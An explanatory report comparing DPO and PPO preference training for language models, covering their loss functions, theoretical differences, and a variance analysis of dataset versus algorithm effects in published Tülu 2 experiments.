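# Preference data and training algorithm as causes of aligned behavior in language models

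## Preference pairs, DPO, PPO and how their effects are compared

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first pre-train it on a very large body of writing, which gives it wide knowledge but leaves it an unreliable assistant that may answer a question with more questions. Two further stages usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example answers. In preference training, they train it on preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, labeled "chosen" and "rejected" according to which one a person or another model judged better. Preference training aims to produce a model that follows instructions, avoids falsehoods and declines harmful requests without losing its other skills. Researchers call such a model aligned.

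Two algorithms dominate the published work on preference training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes responses and learns from their scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on preference pairs. The choice of pairs and the choice of algorithm both affect the result. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ranked the effect of the data above that of the algorithm. How much such a ranking means depends on what counts as data, what counts as algorithm, and how their effects are measured.

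### One pair through PPO

In a made-up preference pair, the prompt asks how to get mould off a bathroom ceiling. One response suggests diluted bleach and an open window. The other recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. A labeler picks the first response.

The standard method dates back to OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yields many preference pairs. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different labeler would have reversed a fair number of the pairs.

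PPO uses the pair only to build a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers usually make it from a copy of the SFT model by replacing the final layer, and then adjust its weights to minimize this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma(\delta_\phi), \quad\text{where}\quad \delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

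The prompt is $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ (w for "winner"), and the rejected one is $y_l$ (l for "loser"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\phi$ is the model's weights. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

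The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of contests in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two sides' strengths. Suppose the reward model scores the open-window answer 1.4 and the ammonia answer 0.4. The implied probability that a labeler picks the open-window answer is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31.

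After that, the two written responses play no further part. The SFT model receives a prompt and writes a new response, and the reward model scores it. The prompt need not come from the labeled pairs at all: OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and a separate 31,000, without human labels, for the PPO stage. PPO then looks for the weights that solve

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_\pi,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

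$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ is the set of prompts. The left-hand term is the average score of responses that the model in training writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. If a response has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the log ratio is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.05$, the usual PPO setting of Ivison and colleagues, the penalty takes about 0.12 off its score. The penalty matters because a reward model is only reliable on text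 resembling its training data, and without the penalty the model in training can start producing strange text that happens to score well.

In PPO, the model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the response is scored only when it is complete. Another network, the value model, therefore predicts from the unfinished response how much reward is still to come. Training makes tokens more likely when they lead to a better outcome than predicted, and less likely when they lead to a worse one. PPO also clips each update, which limits how much a single response that scores well by chance can change the model.

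### The same pair through DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the PPO objective has an exact solution on paper. For any reward function $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can turn the equation around and solve for the reward:

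$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, is a score for each response:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

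Rafailov and colleagues call this an implicit reward: a response scores high if training has made it more probable than it was at the start. Putting $s_\theta$ into the reward-model loss, where $r_\phi$ stood before, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is again the average over the preference pairs, and the other symbols keep their meanings from above. The weights $\theta$ are the language model's own, so training on this loss changes the model directly.

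For the mould pair, training starts with the model identical to its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, the implied probability of the labeler's choice is one half, and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the open-window answer and lowers that of the ammonia answer. The gradient is weighted by the probability of the wrong order under the implicit rewards, so it shrinks as the model learns the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weight, the model could degenerate.

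The setting $\beta$ determines how far the model has to move to learn a pair. Reaching the 73% in the earlier example requires the two log ratios to differ by $1/\beta$, which is 10 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 for $\beta = 0.01$. A small $\beta$ therefore allows, and in a sense requires, a large departure from the reference model.

So in theory both routes aim at the same model, but this equivalence concerns the exact optimum, which real runs on a limited set of pairs do not reach. In practice, a model trained with DPO generates no text during training and learns only from the two stored texts in each pair. PPO keeps four models in memory and DPO only two (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). For a model with 13 billion parameters and about 60,000 pairs, Ivison and colleagues needed three days for PPO, plus ten hours for the reward model, against nine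 hours for DPO. The difference in time and memory is probably one reason why so many comparisons of datasets use DPO alone.

### What can vary

On the data side, the obvious candidates are the prompts, the responses, the labels and the number of pairs.

- Prompts differ in subject. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, had a judge model (a language model that rates or classifies text) sort the prompts of several open datasets. Requests for information made up 51% of one called HelpSteer and 37% of one called ORPO, while math made up 29% of ORPO.
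- Responses may come from the SFT model, from people, or from other models. Those in UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic dataset, come from models as far apart as GPT-4 and Pythia 12B.
- Labels can change while the texts stay the same. In the SafeRLHF dataset every pair has one label for helpfulness and another for safety. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, took the more helpful response where both were safe and the safer one otherwise. Another rule would have produced different pairs from identical text.
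- Size ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried.

Training algorithms can differ in their loss, the source of the responses the model learns from, the reward model, and the settings. The loss and the source of responses can vary independently, since developers can run DPO on pairs of responses that the model wrote itself (on-policy data). The settings that get the most attention are the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and $\beta$. A good combination of the two for one model and dataset may be a poor one elsewhere, so Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained DPO models over a grid of both values for each model size.

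The reward model belongs partly to the data and partly to the algorithm. It learns from the preference pairs, so new pairs produce a new reward model, but a developer can change its size and training recipe without changing the pairs. Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion on each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and a mixture of about 260,000 pairs. They treat the reward model and the unlabeled prompts for the PPO stage as separate factors. To compare DPO with PPO, they trained each reward model on exactly the pairs that DPO used and drew the PPO prompts from the same dataset. This seems the fairest convention available, but it means that changing the dataset under PPO also changes the reward model and the prompts, so the measured "effect of the data" includes both changes.

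### Main effect, interaction and share of variance

The cleanest way to compare the two choices is a crossed experiment, which trains a model for every combination of dataset and algorithm. Here are made-up scores for two datasets and two algorithms:

| | DPO | PPO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Dataset B | 58 | 64 | 61 |
| Average | 54 | 58 | 56 |

A main effect is the change in score from changing one factor, averaged over all settings of the other. Moving from dataset A to dataset B adds 10 points on average, and moving from DPO to PPO adds 4. Interaction is how much the effect of one factor depends on the setting of the other. Moving from DPO to PPO adds 2 points on dataset A and 6 on dataset B, so the interaction is 4 points. When the interaction is large, "the effect of PPO" is close to meaningless unless one names the dataset.

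The same effects can be expressed as shares of the total variance. The squared distances of the scores from their overall average of 56 add up to 36 + 16 + 4 + 64 = 120. Replacing each score with its row average and repeating the calculation gives 100 for the data. Using column averages instead gives 16 for the algorithm, and the remaining 4 is the interaction. Dividing by 120 gives shares of 83% for the data, 13% for the algorithm and 3% for the interaction. *SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of how scores on alignment benchmarks shift with the testing set-up, also defines a factor's share as its sum of squares over the total.

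With only one training run per combination, the variation in scores that the individual factors don't explain includes both true interaction and noise, because a second run with a different random seed would have given a somewhat different score. Only repeated runs can separate the two. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a paper on pre-training rather than preference training, acknowledges this weakness of the method.

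The other weakness is more serious for comparing data with algorithm. A share of variance depends on which datasets and algorithms were tested. If dataset A in the table were replaced with a dataset C that scores 57 under DPO and 59 under PPO, PPO would still gain 2 points there and 6 on dataset B, so its main effect would still be 4 and the interaction would be unchanged. But because C is nearly as good as B, the sum of squares for the data would fall from 100 to 9, and the total would fall to 29. The algorithm would then account for 55% of the variance and the data for 31%, although neither DPO nor PPO had changed.

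The same thing happens in real grids. *Mix, Don't Tune* compares a data factor (how often scarce Arabic text may repeat in a bilingual training mix) with 25 combinations of training settings. For its largest model, the data factor accounted for 87% of the variance among the 13 best combinations. Adding two more combinations, whose losses were 13–14% worse than the best, cut that to 52%. A researcher could push the data's share towards 100% by including a dataset with scrambled labels, or raise the algorithm's share by including a badly tuned PPO run. Neither percentage would be false, but neither would be much help to a developer choosing between two respectable datasets. Main effects in points, reported with the list of datasets and algorithms, are easier to compare across studies than percentages of variance.

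### Outcomes and the benchmarks that recur

Most studies score models on a set of public benchmarks, grouped by the kind of behavior they test.

| Outcome | Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1 and 2 | How often a judge model picks the response over a baseline model's; version 2 has a length-controlled score |
| | MT-Bench | A judge model's ratings in two-turn conversations |
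| | Arena-Hard | Judge-model comparisons on difficult user requests |
| | IFEval | Constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum word count |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
| Safety | ToxiGen | How often the model writes toxic text about particular groups |
| | XSTest | Refusing unsafe requests while answering safe ones that look similar |
| Reasoning | GSM8K | Grade-school math word problems |
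| | Big Bench Hard (BBH) | A mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks |
| Coding | HumanEval+ and MBPP+ | Short programs, which must pass tests |
| Factual knowledge | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions across academic subjects |

No standard benchmark is dedicated to style, meaning length, formatting and tone. Researchers measure it directly, for example by counting words, or indirectly through the scores of judge models, which tend to favor longer answers. Mahadik and colleagues divide benchmarks into a chat group, scored by a judge model, and a static group, scored by fixed rules.

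Two papers can use the same benchmark differently. Ivison and colleagues have the model write out its answers to TruthfulQA and use two trained classifiers to rate them for truth and informativeness, whereas Mahadik and colleagues include TruthfulQA among their static tests. The papers also compute overall averages differently. Ivison and colleagues average within each category and then across categories, so the two safety tests together weigh as much as the three instruction-following tests. Mahadik and colleagues first rescale each benchmark by its own mean and spread, so a test on which all models score similarly has the same weight as one on which they differ by 20 points.

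## Why DPO and PPO can learn different behavior from the same pairs

In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy (a probability distribution over responses to each prompt), which is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying the probabilities by $e^2$, $e$ and 1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives an optimal policy of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18.

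PPO reaches this target if its reward model is correct and training reaches the optimum. DPO learns from the labels alone. If labelers compare all three pairs many times and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they pick $y_1$ over $y_2$ 73% of the time, $y_2$ over $y_3$ 73% of the time, and $y_1$ over $y_3$ 88% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards reproduce these percentages. The target is the only set of probabilities that does this and adds up to 1.

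Suppose the preference data contain no comparisons involving $y_3$. The labels then fix only the ratio between the other two responses, making $y_1$ 1.81 times as probable as $y_2$. The target policy satisfies this, but so does a policy that assigns probabilities of 0.064, 0.036 and 0.90 to $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and both have the same DPO loss.

If the pairs covered every possible response and training were exact, DPO and PPO would agree. On this view, any remaining difference comes from incomplete coverage or imperfect optimization. Coverage is always incomplete in practice, because a dataset typically has only one or a few pairs per prompt, and the number of possible responses is enormous.

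### Theorem 4.1 and its three-response example

Xu and colleagues proved that every policy PPO can arrive at, given a reward model with the lowest possible loss on the pairs, also minimizes the DPO loss. They also showed that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot arrive at with such a reward model.

A policy that PPO derives from a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss. The implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ turns any policy into a reward function, and the exact solution of the PPO objective turns any reward function back into a policy. The DPO loss of a policy equals the reward-model loss of the matching reward function, so both losses have the same minimum value. The policy minimizes the DPO loss even if the reward model overrates some odd response and PPO exploits the error, so dropping the reward model does not protect DPO from this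 kind of failure.

For the second half, Xu and colleagues used an example with three responses and one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A possible DPO result | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Because the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, its terms cancel and the loss reduces to

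$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\!\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

where $a$ is the probability of $y_1$ and $b$ that of $y_2$. The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so it doesn't matter whether the other 90% goes to $y_1$ or to $y_3$. PPO could never end at the policy in the last row. The KL penalty contains $\log(0.9/0)$, which is infinite.

### Testing the argument

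The example works only if the reference probability of $y_3$ is exactly zero. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite response is possible. If $y_3$ has any positive reference probability, a DPO minimizer that gives every response a positive probability corresponds to a finite reward function. That reward function fits the pairs as well as any other, and PPO run on it would end at the same policy. Under the proof's mapping, DPO and PPO can therefore reach the same policies, provided the reward model can be any function.

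A tiny reference probability doesn't offer much protection either. If $y_3$ has a reference probability of one in a million and $\beta$ is 0.1, Xu and colleagues' default, a reward model that rates $y_3$ about 1.5 points above $y_1$ is enough to make $y_3$ nine times as probable as $y_1$ at PPO's optimum.

The theorem also describes sets of minimizers, and which minimizer gradient descent approaches is not random. In a simple model with one adjustable score per response and a softmax on top, each DPO update on the pair raises the score of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount, and leaves that of $y_3$ unchanged. If the probabilities start at 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, raising the score of $y_1$ by one and lowering that of $y_2$ by one gives 0.875, 0.118 and 0.0065. The probability of $y_3$ falls, so training moves away from the policy in the last row of the table. The probability of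 $y_3$ can rise if the model initially prefers the rejected response. Starting from 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the same change in scores gives 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38, so some of the probability taken from $y_2$ goes to $y_3$, even though the labelers expressed no opinion about $y_3$.

In this simple model the chosen response always gains probability. In a real network all responses share the same weights, so an update aimed at two responses also shifts the probabilities of others, and the chosen response can lose probability too. Researchers call this likelihood displacement or probability displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that in Pythia-410M, a small model trained on a public set of human comparisons, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can both fall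 while the gap between them widens in favor of the chosen response.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that when the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses falls, responses outside the data become more likely, because probabilities sum to one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked one such response in a toy experiment. Its probability rose during DPO, which the paper attributes to the high probability it already had after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If so, DPO's result would depend heavily on the SFT model. This isn't necessarily harmful, since the responses that become more likely may be good ones.

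The part of Xu and colleagues' argument that holds up is that the DPO loss has no term for any response outside the pairs, which is a weaker claim than their theorem. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises the likelihood of a response that wins its comparisons more often than the current implicit rewards imply. A response that appears in no comparison has no winning rate, so its probability depends on side effects of the other updates. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already traced the problem to the KL term, which cannot work properly when the pairs and the reference model cover different responses. One way to restore the missing term is that of *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), which adds to the DPO loss an average of $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}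 - \log\pi$ over responses drawn from another model. If that model is the reference model, the addition amounts to a KL penalty.

PPO's standard objective also applies to responses outside the preference pairs. When the model begins to favor an unlabeled response during training, it generates that response, the reward model scores it, and the KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model. But the reward model was not trained on a label for that response, so its score is a generalization from the labeled pairs.

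### The 8-by-8 test

Xu and colleagues tested both parts of this in a synthetic setting with eight prompts and eight responses to each. They fixed one response per prompt as the best and generated random preference pairs that covered only some of the combinations. Small neural networks served as the language model and the reward model.

DPO and PPO's reward model both made errors on responses that the preference pairs did not cover. DPO made some of these responses more probable than they had been under the reference model, raising the probability from 0.11 to 0.23 in the marked cases. The reward model gave some of them high scores, but PPO still kept the uncovered responses improbable and found the best response for each prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty.

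Unlike the three-response example, the test shows that ordinary training of a network can produce the failure. But it is a single illustration, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens or how much it matters in a model that writes text. Another result in the same paper also makes the KL penalty explanation look doubtful. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons of assistant responses, with several values of $\beta$, and scored it with a reward model not used in training. PPO scored 0.718 at the default setting and 0.705 with $\beta = 0$, which removes the penalty. DPO scored 0.611. If the penalty were the main reason for PPO's lead, removing it should have lowered PPO's score by more than 0.013.

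On this evidence, a more likely explanation is that the reward model generalizes fairly well to new responses, and PPO keeps using it to score whatever the model currently writes. This would also fit Xu and colleagues' larger experiments on safety and coding, where PPO mostly did better. But the reward model's scores might miss some of the strange text that the penalty is meant to prevent, so the question isn't settled.

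### When the model cannot represent the best policy

Besides missing pairs and imperfect training, there is a cause, described in work from 2025 and 2026, that would remain even with unlimited pairs covering every response. The derivation of DPO assumes the model can give any probability to any response. But a real network has a fixed number of weights, far fewer than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it can produce only some policies.

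Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, proved that DPO then finds the closest match to the true rewards among the implicit rewards the model can produce, and that each comparison counts towards "closest" in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. Their example again has three responses, this time with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model starts out uniform and has a single weight $\theta$:

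$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{Z}\big[e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big]$$

$Z$ is the sum of the three terms, and a positive $\theta$ favors the first response over the second, which is the best. Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first response and the third. The first is better and wins most of them, and the model can reproduce this only by making $\theta$ positive. With $\beta = 2$, DPO ends up near $\theta = 0.5$, with probabilities of 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. Policy optimization on the true rewards would have made $\theta$ negative and raised the average.

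Every label in this example is correct, and every pair of responses appears in the data. The objection to Theorem 4.1, that training might never find the bad minimizer, does not apply here because the loss has a single minimum. Gopalan and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier counterexample by Song and colleagues, in which a policy far from the reference model has an implicit reward close to the true one. It is unclear whether DPO would ever output that policy.

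DPO would produce different models from two datasets that had the same responses and equally accurate labels and differed only in how often each comparison appeared. Given enough labels, a reward model able to represent all three rewards would learn the same thing from both. A crossed experiment could detect this kind of interaction between data and algorithm. It is unclear how large the interaction would be in a language model, since a network with billions of weights is much more flexible than the model in this example.

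### Which route wins depends on which network falls short

A reward model can also be too limited for its task. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyzed the combinations in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assumed unlimited pairs drawn from the reference model, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and exact optimization, which replaces PPO in the second stage. They scored each final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

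| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the best policy** | Both reach it | DPO at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | PPO at least as good | Either can win; equal if both networks can represent the same rewards |

The example for the lower left cell has two equally good responses and one worthless one, starting from a uniform reference model. The language model can only give the worthless response a score midway between the scores of the two good ones. When $\beta$ is small, PPO heavily favors one good response, which leaves little probability for the other two responses. DPO is trained to match the comparisons, which would require both good responses to score above the worthless one. Since that is impossible, DPO's loss is lowest when the model stays at the reference, however large the difference in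 reward. DPO therefore leaves the share of good responses at two thirds, while PPO can raise it close to 100%.

Shi and colleagues get the opposite result when they limit the reward model instead. The reward model then learns to rate all three responses equally, so PPO has nothing to optimize, while DPO reaches the best policy. Gopalan and colleagues fairly call the first example degenerate because of its symmetry. In their own example, which lacks that symmetry, DPO does worse than leaving the policy unchanged.

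Shi and colleagues tested the table's predictions on safety preferences with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a version of DPO that draws fresh responses during training. They weakened language models by freezing the first half of the layers, and reward models by freezing everything except the last layers. As the table predicts, PPO did better with a perfect reward model and a weakened language model, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weakened, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. These experiments demonstrate the theory under controlled conditions, but on a model far smaller than those in the experiments that compare datasets.

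### Why rewards may be easier to learn

Developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the language model, so it isn't obvious which should be worse at fitting the preferences. Shi and colleagues argue that the language model has the harder task. A reward model scores finished responses, whereas a language model that follows the same preferences must learn how good the likely continuations of every unfinished response are. In the mould example, a response that begins "Mix the bleach with" might continue with water or ammonia. The reward model only has to score the complete sentence, but the language model has to account for both endings, and for how probable the reference model makes each, before it picks the next word.

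DPO could therefore need more pairs. Shi and colleagues analyzed a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only $k$ of the network's $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the error of a reward model trained to find a few relevant features shrinks in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while the error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. Experiments with GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs were consistent with this analysis: reward models gained an advantage over DPO as the number of pairs fell.

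This advantage is easy to overstate. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that about 4% to 8% of features matter in a fine-tuned reward model. With $d = 4{,}096$ features, common in models with 7 billion parameters, the formulas imply that DPO's error is roughly 1.6 to 2.9 times the reward model's, ignoring constants that the theory does not specify. The proof that DPO cannot do better also requires on the order of $d^2$ pairs, about 17 million here, but the largest dataset that Ivison and colleagues tried had 500,000. Finally, the proof assumes that the reward model is trained with a special method that exploits sparsity, whereas the standard loss does not.

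*DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a new way to train on a reward model, so these results favor its method, but it describes the separation as stylized and does not claim that learning a reward first is always better. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that the merits of each approach depend on how expressive the models are, how much data there is, and how badly the assumptions fail.

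The table is also hard to apply to published comparisons because nobody measures beforehand whether a reward model can represent the true reward, so either outcome fits one of the cells afterwards. Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's win in Ivison and colleagues' work to a good reward model, and DPO's win in the original DPO paper to a poor one, built on GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data. Both explanations are plausible, but neither tests the theory. A test would keep the preference pairs fixed, strengthen only the reward model, and see whether PPO's lead over DPO grows. Ivison and colleagues come close to that design by training reward models of two sizes on the same pairs.

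## Five datasets crossed with two algorithms in the Tülu 2 experiments

The ranking of data above algorithm comes from a June 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that Ai2 had already fine-tuned on example answers, and trained it separately with DPO and PPO on each of five datasets. The model is several generations old, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current models.

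The five datasets came from 14 that had first been compared using DPO alone. Three were the best performers of their type: StackExchange from the web, HH-RLHF from human labelers, and UltraFeedback from language models. The other two were Nectar, a synthetic dataset that ranked second overall, and the 2023 release of data from Chatbot Arena, a platform where volunteers vote on chatbots' answers. Chatbot Arena had been one of the weakest of the 14, while the other four had done comparatively well.

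The researchers trained models with both algorithms on the same labeled pairs. To save computing time, they cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback. Chatbot Arena has only 20,465 pairs, and they used all of them. This cap removes most of the influence of dataset size, which can be considerable. A model trained with DPO on all 500,000 StackExchange pairs scored 67.4 in truthfulness, compared with 56.2 for one trained on the reduced set.

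They then tested each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. Each cell below lists the DPO score, then the PPO score. The last column is the mean of the six category scores.

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 55.3 / 56.0 | 50.9 / 52.0 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 52.8 / 54.4 | 61.0 / 62.2 |
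| Nectar | 55.6 / 55.2 | 45.8 / 51.2 | 39.0 / 45.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 48.4 / 47.4 | 58.4 / 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 55.2 / 54.9 | 47.6 / 48.6 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 46.6 / 47.0 | 57.8 / 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 55.3 / 55.1 | 47.8 / 47.8 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 46.7 / 47.4 | 56.7 / 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 55.4 / 55.2 | 50.2 / 49.2 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 50.8 / 49.7 | 54.7 / 55.9 |
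| **Mean change, DPO to PPO** | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO has a higher average than DPO on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The datasets rank in the same order under both algorithms, with Chatbot Arena lowest and UltraFeedback highest. Among these five, a developer who used DPO to choose a dataset, which takes less compute, would have chosen the best one for PPO too.

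PPO scored higher than DPO in coding on all five datasets. Much of this lead comes from StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar, where DPO lowered the model's coding score below the 45.1 it had after SFT, before preference training. PPO stayed above 45.1 on every dataset.

The gains in the other categories depend on one or two datasets. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it is 12.1 points ahead. On the other four datasets it is 0.2 points behind on average. In reasoning, Nectar accounts for most of PPO's lead, which would drop from 1.3 to 0.3 points without it. Nectar also accounts for much of PPO's deficit in truthfulness. PPO beats DPO in that category only on UltraFeedback.

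Ivison and colleagues offer as an explanation for the reasoning result that models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their steps on math and reasoning problems, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. They don't explain why PPO would have this effect. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, wrote in his slides for a talk the following month, "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why" (Lambert, 2024, *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*). He marked the slides as containing data that was not final.

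PPO and DPO nearly tied in instruction following, but their relative performance varied by benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model, PPO scored an average of 3.4 points higher. The category score averages three benchmarks and differed by only 0.1 points, so PPO must have scored about 3 points lower on AlpacaEval 1 and IFEval combined. Ivison and colleagues report that PPO also tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1, so the loss must have been on IFEval, the only one of the three that does not use a judge model.

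### Shares of variance

Ivison and colleagues do not calculate how much of the variance each factor accounts for. The calculation below is this report's own, based on their published scores and using the same method as the made-up example with datasets A and B.

The ten overall averages have a mean of 58.06. The two scores for each dataset average as follows:

| Dataset | Mean of DPO and PPO | Distance from 58.06 | Squared |
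|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 57.00 | −1.06 | 1.12 |
| Chatbot Arena | 55.30 | −2.76 | 7.62 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.85 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Nectar | 58.55 | +0.49 | 0.24 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.60 | +3.54 | 12.53 |

The squares add up to 21.56. Each dataset mean is the average of two runs, so the sum of squares for the data is twice that, or 43.11.

The five DPO runs average 57.72 and the five PPO runs 58.40, each 0.34 from the overall mean of 58.06. Squaring 0.34 and multiplying by ten runs gives 1.16 for the algorithm. The squared distances of the ten scores from the overall mean add up to 44.78. Subtracting 43.11 for the dataset and 1.16 for the algorithm leaves 0.51 for interaction and noise together.

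Dividing by the total gives about 96% for the dataset, 3% for the algorithm and 1% for the remainder. The same steps for the individual categories produce very different splits. (Rounding means that some rows do not add up to exactly 100.)

| Score | Dataset | Algorithm | Remainder | Total sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 96% | 3% | 1% | 44.8 |
| Instruction following | 96% | 0% | 4% | 67.7 |
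| Safety | 89% | 2% | 9% | 665.7 |
| Truthfulness | 88% | 5% | 8% | 342.6 |
| Reasoning | 52% | 12% | 35% | 34.0 |
| Factuality | 50% | 2% | 48% | 0.8 |
| Coding | 43% | 37% | 20% | 57.4 |

The choice of dataset matters much more than the algorithm on benchmarks that measure what the model is inclined to write, such as whether it follows instructions, refuses or repeats a misconception. In coding, the two choices matter about equally. In reasoning, the two main effects leave a third of the variance unexplained, mostly because PPO gains 5.4 points on Nectar and almost nothing on the other datasets. The ten factuality scores all lie between 54.9 and 56.0, a spread so small that splitting it up is close to meaningless.

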